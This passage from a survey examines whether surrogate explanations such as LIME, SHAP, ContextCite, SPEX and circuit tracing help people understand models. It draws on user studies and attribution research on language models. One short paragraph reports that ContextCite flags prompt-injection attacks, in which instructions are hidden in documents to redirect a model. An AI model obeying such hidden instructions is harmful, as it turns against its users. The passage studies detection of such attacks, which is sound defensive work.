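The models used sentences from film reviews to predict whether a review was positive, or census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, students were correct about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw explanations, with both kinds of test combined.

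| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| A rule that makes the prediction very likely | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A similar example | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Steps to an input with a different prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the gain from LIME on census records was statistically significant (p = 0.014). That result is encouraging but not conclusive, because ten comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about 13% of the time even if no explanation had any effect. The other results don't rule out useful gains, because most of the estimates have a margin of error of around nine or ten points.

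One failure shows why LIME may have helped less with text. The model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, but its prediction became negative after several words changed. Students had to predict this new output. LIME's explanation had a constant of 0.91 and gave five words weights smaller than 0.04, which suggests that no small edit would matter. LIME gets its weights by deleting words, so the weights carry no information about the replacement words.

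The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. The combined explanations got some of the best ratings on census records, where they helped least.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) compared LIME with SHAP in a study of 46 people with technical backgrounds. Both methods explained a model that sorted homes into three price classes. In a trial run, participants had relied on what they already believed about features such as crime, so the researchers renamed the features F1 to F5. People understood SHAP's charts significantly less well when the model was close to choosing a different class. Showing explanations of the model's mistakes, and of similar cases with different predictions, helped users of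 both methods predict its behaviour. Every participant saw explanations from one method or the other, so the study does not show whether either is better than no explanation.

Other simulation studies have had mixed results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes one in which highlighting parts of an image did not help people predict a model's answers to questions about it. In another, people could use some explanations of text to predict the output without seeing the text. Because human studies are slow and expensive, some researchers now use language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. If a simulator can predict the output without the explanation, its success does not show whether the explanation would help a person.

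### Do data scientists read the charts correctly?

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who use these tools professionally. They gave 11 data scientists a data set and either boosted trees with SHAP charts or an additive model (GAM) with its curves. They also planted problems of a kind that data scientists meet at work. For example, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, the average, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

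Participants found an average of about 2.5 of the six issues. Four of the 11 noticed the problem with age. Another saw the jump, could not explain it, and decided it made sense because the chart showed it so clearly. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

In a survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction represented. Another 16.4% were partly right, and more than half did not understand the scores at all. Many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels. These figures combine users of both tools, so additive explanations are difficult to read even when the model is additive.

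People who saw the GAM's charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people who saw SHAP's. But the two software packages used different charts and different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation method.

Kaur and colleagues also rearranged the feature names on the charts shown to about half of the respondents, so that the least important features appeared the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. Across the whole survey, about two-thirds of respondents leaned towards deployment. Respondents with more experience of machine learning were more cautious.

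### Finding a cue the model shouldn't use

One main reason to explain a model is to find out whether it relies on a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. A model that estimates age from X-rays of hands might rely on a hospital's tag if the tag appears only on children's images.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained some image models that relied on spurious cues and others that didn't. They asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a model that recognises dog breeds. Only some of the participants knew which cues to look for.

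For the models that relied on a cue, the median rating fell from 4 without explanations to 3, which is neutral, with SmoothGrad's maps of the important pixels, whether or not participants knew about the possible cues. Only a method called TCAV led people to reject the faulty model, with a median rating of 2, and only when they knew about the cues. TCAV measures the effect of a concept that the user chooses in advance.

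The maps could also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog pictures with a tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore learn very little about whether the model used it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown cue, and argues that some of them may. But even if an explanation contains a trace of the cue, a person still has to notice it and recognise it as a fault.

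These experiments used images and did not include LIME or SHAP. A named column in a table may be easier to recognise as suspicious than a region of an image. However, a 2019 study cited by Kumar and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a model's predictions were correct.

### Decisions about fraud

Understanding a model better does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, tested explanations on a real task with three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's model automatically approved or rejected most payments, and the analysts reviewed the ones it was unsure about. For the experiment, the researchers chose payments so that half were fraudulent.

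| Information shown | Accuracy | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Details and model score | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 |

TreeInterpreter is an attribution method for tree models. With the score alone, the analysts worked faster but did little better than chance, possibly because the score gives little information about payments that are hard for the model to classify. With explanations, they regained some of the lost accuracy, but the gains over the score alone were not statistically significant. The researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so they could easily have missed a real gain of eight or nine points. The analysts also went through the three stages in a fixed order, so practice may have affected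 the results.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the true fraud rate of 15% and let analysts pass a payment to a senior colleague. They measured the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions instead of measuring accuracy, so a mistake on a $1,000 order counted for more than one on a $20 order. They used 500 payments in each condition and added random and irrelevant explanations for comparison. They found no evidence that LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter improved the analysts' decisions.

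The studies by Jesus and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues largely agree about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their result as drastically different from the earlier one, which they say was a significant gain in accuracy, but Jesus and colleagues reported that gain as not significant. Both studies relied on the same few analysts and the same retailer, and other kinds of work could give different results.

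A test of whether explanations help needs a condition in which people see the model's predictions without explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an experiment in which five anaesthetists were better at anticipating low blood oxygen when they had a model's predictions with SHAP explanations. The experiment had no predictions-only condition, so the predictions could account for the whole improvement.

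### The 2026 audit of Shapley variants

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the choice of value function matters to the people who read Shapley values. Their 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about cases from five data sets on credit, income, maternal health and fraud. Participants always saw the model's score, and sometimes also a chart of the four largest attributions. The charts had the same design for all eight Shapley variants, so only the numbers and the features shown could differ.

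None of the variants reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds without an explanation, and all of these differences could be due to chance. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects. With the best-performing variant, someone who is right 70% of the time without explanations might be right about 65% to 80% of the time.

Explanations had a clearer effect on confidence. The odds of reporting greater confidence were about 1.5 to 1.6 times as high with conditional values, with counterfactual values, and with the average input as the baseline. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They write in their summary that explanations consistently raised confidence, but the increase was statistically clear for only about half of the variants.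 With ordinary marginal values, for example, the odds were 1.11 times as high, which could easily be chance.

People found explanations clearest when the method sampled a value for each absent feature separately, and they found an all-zero baseline confusing. Better scores on deletion tests and similar metrics were not associated with greater clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when an explanation concentrated on a few features. A developer who uses these metrics to select a method may choose one that users don't find clearer.

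### Trusting a model that uses race

Greater confidence in a model does most harm when the model should be rejected. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) reports a study of this with 41 law students and a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which the students had said it should not use. Each student saw either the model or one of several rule-based explanations of it, and said whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

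Only 9.1% of the students who saw the model trusted it, as did 10% of those who saw an explanation that mentioned race and gender. When the explanation left out race and gender, 88% trusted the model. This explanation still agreed with the model's predictions in 98.2% of cases. Each group had only about ten students, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The researchers designed this explanation to mislead, so the experiment shows that an explanation can mislead people into trusting a model, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary methods do so.

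High fidelity was possible because other features carried much of the same information as race and gender, just as c can stand in for a in the small model. So a feature's absence from a surrogate is not evidence that the primary model ignores it.

Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other participants ask for separate explanations by race and gender, and only one trusted the model. The test was very small, but it suggests that people are harder to mislead when they can choose what to ask. Someone who can run the model can also check directly whether it uses race, by changing the race in an input.

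### Should the primary model be replaced?

Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions people should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. A readable surrogate that matched the primary model everywhere could replace it, and any other surrogate will sometimes mislead readers, who usually can't tell when.

The bail experiment suggests that the problem goes further than this, because the explanation would have misled people even if it had matched every prediction. Using that surrogate to make the decisions would have made the explanation true, since race and gender would no longer be inputs, but the decisions would have been almost the same as before and therefore still unfair.

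The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model depends on the task. On the census data used by Kaur and colleagues, the GAM was 90.7% accurate and the boosted trees 90.4%, so there was no reason to prefer the trees. But in Eshbaugh's experiment on insurance costs, a linear model's predictions were clearly worse than a neural network's.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) advises training a GAM on the same data before relying on SHAP. If the GAM easily matches the black box's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, SHAP can generally be trusted on that data set. If it can't, users should be wary. This test sharpens Rudin's dilemma, because a GAM that passes could often replace the black box, leaving little need for SHAP.

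Matching a black box's predictions is a stricter test than matching its accuracy. Two models that are right 90.7% and 90.4% of the time could disagree on almost 19% of cases if they never made the same mistake. A GAM with the same accuracy as the black box may therefore be a good replacement for it without accurately describing how it behaves.

### When the model has to stay

One reply to Rudin is that some primary models can't be replaced. *InstaSHAP* describes the gap between GAMs and black boxes as extremely large for practical tasks with images and language. In other cases, the people using the explanations lack the authority to replace the model. Jesus and colleagues had no permission to change the retailer's fraud model, and a journalist who investigates a company's model usually can't change it either. Rudin's advice still applies to the company, which could choose a different model,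 but it doesn't help the analyst or the journalist.

This reply shows that some people need a way to examine a black box, but not that surrogates provide one. The two fraud experiments, where the model could not be replaced, found no reliable improvement in decisions.

Defenders of surrogates can also reply that an approximate explanation is good enough for finding errors. LIME revealed that the classifier relied on the word "Posting", and the extracted tree led physicians to the harmful pattern in the diabetes model. Neither explanation had to be right everywhere, because the researchers could check the suspected fault against the data or the primary model. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study missed more than half of the planted issues, and the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study did not use attributions to reject faulty models.

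These results support using surrogates to find possible faults in a model, but not to rule faults out. Checking a fault that a surrogate wrongly suggests takes some time. But when a surrogate shows nothing suspicious, its users have nothing to check, and the model may still have a serious fault, as it did when the law students saw no mention of race in the explanation.

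## Do surrogates work for language models with thousands of inputs?

A language model's output is much harder to explain than a prediction made from a row of a table. The model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a prompt that includes a few documents can contain thousands of them. Measuring the effect of removing each of 1,000 words takes 1,000 runs of the model, each requiring a lot of computation, and doing the same for each pair of words takes another 499,500.

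Meaning also depends on combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive. The scores don't show that the words form a double negative, in which "fails" is praise only when it follows "never".

It is also unclear how best to remove a word. Some methods delete it and others replace it with a placeholder token, but either can produce text unlike what people write. Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that places John in Boston and then Charlie in New York, then mentions a city that "he" visits. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

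Finally, a language model outputs text, but a surrogate has to be fitted to a number. The usual solution is to keep the original response fixed and calculate the probability the model assigns to it after each change to the prompt.

### Which sentences did a response rely on?

ContextCite is close to LIME with sentences as the features. It removes each sentence of the supplied documents with a probability of one half, runs the model on what is left, and records the probability of the original response. It repeats this a few dozen times. It then converts each probability p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and uses the Lasso to fit a linear model to the results, with each sentence's coefficient as its score.

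Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with 32 to 256 model calls per response. In one example, 32 calls were enough for a text of 98 sentences. So few calls can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In theory, the number of calls needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only logarithmically with the total number of sentences. The longest text in the tests had 872 sentences, and every prompt had to fit within 8,192 tokens.

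With 32 calls, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning, and removing one sentence at a time. Its scores also did well at ranking the effects of removing random groups of sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) cites such rankings as evidence that linear surrogates are often faithful. But scores can rank effects correctly and still get their sizes wrong. Kang and colleagues measured the sizes for questions about texts of 64 to 127 sentences. A linear surrogate fitted to around 30,000 altered prompts had an R² of only 0.53. More calls would hardly have helped, so roughly half of the variation seems to come from interactions between sentences.

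One likely cause is repetition. Suppose two sentences each contain the answer to a question, and the converted probability of the response is 5 if the model receives either sentence and −5 if it receives neither. Without the Lasso's penalty, the best linear surrogate gives each sentence a coefficient of 5.

| Sentences kept | Actual value | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 7.5 |
| One | 5 | 2.5 |
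| Neither | −5 | −2.5 |

The surrogate correctly predicts a drop of 10 when both sentences are removed, but it also predicts a drop of 5 when only one is removed, where the real drop is zero. Scoring sentences by removing them one at a time would be worse for finding sources, because both would score zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues advise users to hold out a few altered prompts and check the surrogate against them.

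ContextCite can also miss a source when a statement follows from earlier text in the response. Suppose a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. Removing the source of the birth year from the prompt may not affect the second statement, because the birth year is already in the response. This problem is worse in long conversations, where each step builds on earlier ones. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses it by attributing a statement to earlier steps, then attributing those steps in turn. With ContextCite's scores and the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the share of true sources recovered from 41.6% to 85.7%.

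ContextCite measures how much a sentence influenced the response, so a sentence can support the response and still get a low score. The model may have learned the fact in training and not needed the sentence.

This makes ContextCite useful for detecting *prompt injection*, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a document. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, the hidden instruction got the highest score. The rates were 90% and 85% in two tests on a smaller model, but with only about 20 cases each. ContextCite did worse when the attack changed the response only slightly.

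### Faster attribution to single parts of a prompt

If the question is only what happens when one token disappears, newer work shows that the number of model calls need not grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, turn each token down gradually instead of deleting it, and use the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of removing it completely. Their method estimates the effects for all tokens to within an error of about ε, using a number of calls proportional to

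√(log(1/ε)) / ε.

For an error of 0.01, this is about 215 before a constant factor, whether the prompt has 1,000 tokens or 100,000. They also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do fundamentally better.

The guarantee assumes that the model is *stable*, which roughly means that the total strength of the interactions among r tokens falls quickly as r increases and has a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt's length. Liaw and colleagues found results consistent with this on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the method needs access to the model's internal calculations, so customers of a closed model can't use it. The method would still give a score of zero to both sentences in the example above.

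*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate model in advance, which then attributes responses to sentences without calling the language model. The paper leaves long, complex prompts to future work. *RoPE-LIME* (2026), a version of LIME for language models, tests its sampling settings almost entirely on inputs with fewer than 12 features. A method built for language models therefore may not work on long prompts.

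### Searching for a few important interactions

SPEX includes the interactions that a linear surrogate leaves out. It represents the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. If every word is present or absent with equal probability, these are the functional ANOVA terms. With 1,000 words there are 2^1000 terms, so SPEX assumes that only a few are large and that each of those involves only a few words.

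It finds the large terms by choosing carefully which words to mask:

1. SPEX chooses sets of masks that sort the terms into 256 groups and reveal only the total of each group. It does this in three different ways. If few terms are large, many groups contain only one large term.
2. To identify that term, SPEX repeats the runs with some words switched, so that masked words return and visible ones disappear. Switching a word reverses the sign of every term that includes it. If the sign reverses for "never" and for "fails" but not for "acting", the term includes the first two words and not the third.
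3. SPEX subtracts the terms it has found from the other groups that contain them, which may leave a single large term in some of those groups, and searches again.

Switching 1,000 words one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX switches many words at once, in patterns taken from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. With these patterns, about 55 repetitions are enough for terms of up to five words, even if smaller terms distort some of the signs. Including the original runs, an input of about 1,000 to 2,000 words takes 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 model calls.

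Kang and colleagues tested the surrogates on 10,000 random masks per input. The table gives the average R², with LIME for comparison.

| Task | Size of input | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a passage | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Questions about a passage | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 |
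| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

SPEX did better in every row, but it still failed to explain 29% of the variation for the longest reviews and 45% for the longest passages. The passages are the better test of a modern language model because the reviews went to DistilBERT, a small classifier that normally accepts at most 512 tokens. The later words of the longest reviews may never have reached it.

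SHAP did far worse, with an R² of −17.31 on the longest reviews. A random mask removes about half the words, and KernelSHAP gives such cases the least weight. The scores for SPEX only measure how well it predicts the model's response to text with about half its words missing, and the model may respond differently to a small, sensible edit.

In one case study, GPT-4o mini got a trivial variant of the trolley problem wrong 92.1% of the time. In this variant, the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. According to SPEX, the two uses of "trolley" interacted with "pulling" and "lever" to push the model towards the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the standard puzzle too well. That is plausible, but the interaction alone doesn't prove it.

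### Ten times fewer calls

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed by using another regularity. When a group of words has a large joint term, the smaller groups within it usually have large terms too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the groups formed by dropping one word from an important group were also important.

Boosted trees are good at finding this kind of structure. ProxySPEX masks random words, runs the language model, and trains boosted trees to predict its outputs. It then calculates the trees' interaction terms exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' fidelity. The reader sees this simplified version because the trees themselves are unreadable.

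ProxySPEX matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls, and its fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than that of linear surrogates. The longest inputs had 512 words, and the experiments used between 9,216 and 36,864 calls for them. ProxySPEX works less well when a large interaction contains no smaller ones, as with exclusive-or.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which improves the step after training by calculating Shapley interaction indices directly from the trees. This is much faster for deep trees. For small inputs, ProxySHAP also corrects for the trees' errors. It had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets and ran on more than 1,000 features. However, Thies and colleagues could compute exact answers by brute force only for inputs with up to 25 features. Their larger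 tests with known answers used tables, graphs and synthetic functions, so ProxySHAP's accuracy on long prompts is still unknown.

All these methods need important interactions to be rare. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) supports this assumption, finding that the top 3% to 5% of interactions reproduced a language model's outputs on masked inputs with very little error. However, the test used every possible mask, which is practical only for short inputs. Three percent of all interactions is about 31 terms with ten features and more than 31,000 with 20, so for these methods to work on a long prompt, the share of interactions that are important has to be almost zero.

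Even 80 or 200 terms are a lot to read, and both SPEX papers acknowledge that people find interactions hard to interpret. On questions that require facts from several articles, the interactions SPEX found matched sentences that people had marked as necessary. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that people had marked these sentences as a plain list, not as combinations, and describes a "persistent semantic gap" between the two. The match shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but it doesn't show that readers would understand how those sentences combine.

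### Replacing part of the model

The surrogates above describe how the prompt affects the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to the steps in between. In each layer of a language model, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP then processes each token. Ameisen and colleagues trained a surrogate for the MLPs that consists of *features*, which here means artificial units inside the surrogate, not parts of the prompt. They used features instead of the model's own neurons because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated concepts.

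The surrogates were trained to minimise the error in reproducing the MLPs' outputs plus a penalty on active features. This is the general method for fitting surrogates, with sparsity as the measure of simplicity. The largest surrogate for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, but only around a hundred were active at each token. Many of the features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as being inside an acronym.

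Replacing the MLPs with this surrogate gives a *replacement model*, whose most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, small errors in one layer can grow in the next, and a surrogate that differs this often can't stand in for the whole model.

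For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add *error terms*. If an MLP outputs 10 and the features give 8, the error term is 2. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values in the original model. With these changes, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. As with the local accuracy of Shapley values, this match is guaranteed in advance, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. The error terms contain whatever the features failed to capture, and the explanation doesn't show where the error terms come from.

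Fixing these quantities also makes the direct effects between features linear. Each feature's effect on another is its activity times a fixed weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of the effects on it. An *attribution graph* shows these effects as arrows from the prompt, through the features, to the output. In one example, the prompt names a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with N, and the model completes it with "DAG". The graph has separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote the letters D, A and G, and these lead to a feature for "DAG".

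The word "National" has hardly any effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by influencing attention, which the method takes as given. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* addresses this gap with a method that traces what causes the model to attend to particular tokens, without using a replacement model, but each result still applies to only one prompt.

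Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. The diagram of the acronym is readable because the researchers grouped similar features and simplified the rest.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model works the way a graph suggests by changing the activity of features and observing the effects. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. This is stronger evidence than matching outputs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced public software for the method, says only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

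### Is a global account in reach?

An attribution graph is local because its error terms, attention patterns and active features all come from one prompt. But the weights between features are partly the same for every prompt, so in principle they could describe the whole model.

Ameisen and colleagues tried this and found the weights harder to interpret than the graphs. Many of the weights are *interference*, connections that look important but have little effect in practice, for example because the two features are rarely active together. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, so even a small proportion of misleading connections would make the useful ones hard to find. The approach worked for one narrow skill, the addition of small numbers.

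One could also fit a tree or a set of rules to the learned features, which would give each question a meaning that a single token or neuron may lack. There seems to be very little work on this. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses rules to describe individual features in attention layers. That could make the parts of a model easier to understand, but one rule for each of 10 million features would be far too many to read. A single tree for the whole model would grow as quickly as it does for a majority vote if an output depends on weak evidence from many features.

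Butler and colleagues came closer to a tree surrogate for a model's internal parts. Working on three layers of Llama-3.1-8B at a time, they switched off random sets of *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention. They trained boosted trees to predict the model's accuracy on history questions from the heads that remained. Interactions between heads mattered more in the later layers, and the surrogate was better than a linear one at choosing heads to remove without losing accuracy. The surrogate is more general than an attribution graph because it describes behaviour across many prompts. But it covers only one subject and a few layers, and it shows which heads matter but not what they do.

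Researchers still lack a complete account of how language models work. Anthropic's interpretability team, which publishes its research on the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, wrote of modern language models in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Some researchers now have narrower aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's move to a "more pragmatic vision", which judges methods by whether they help with safety problems in current models.
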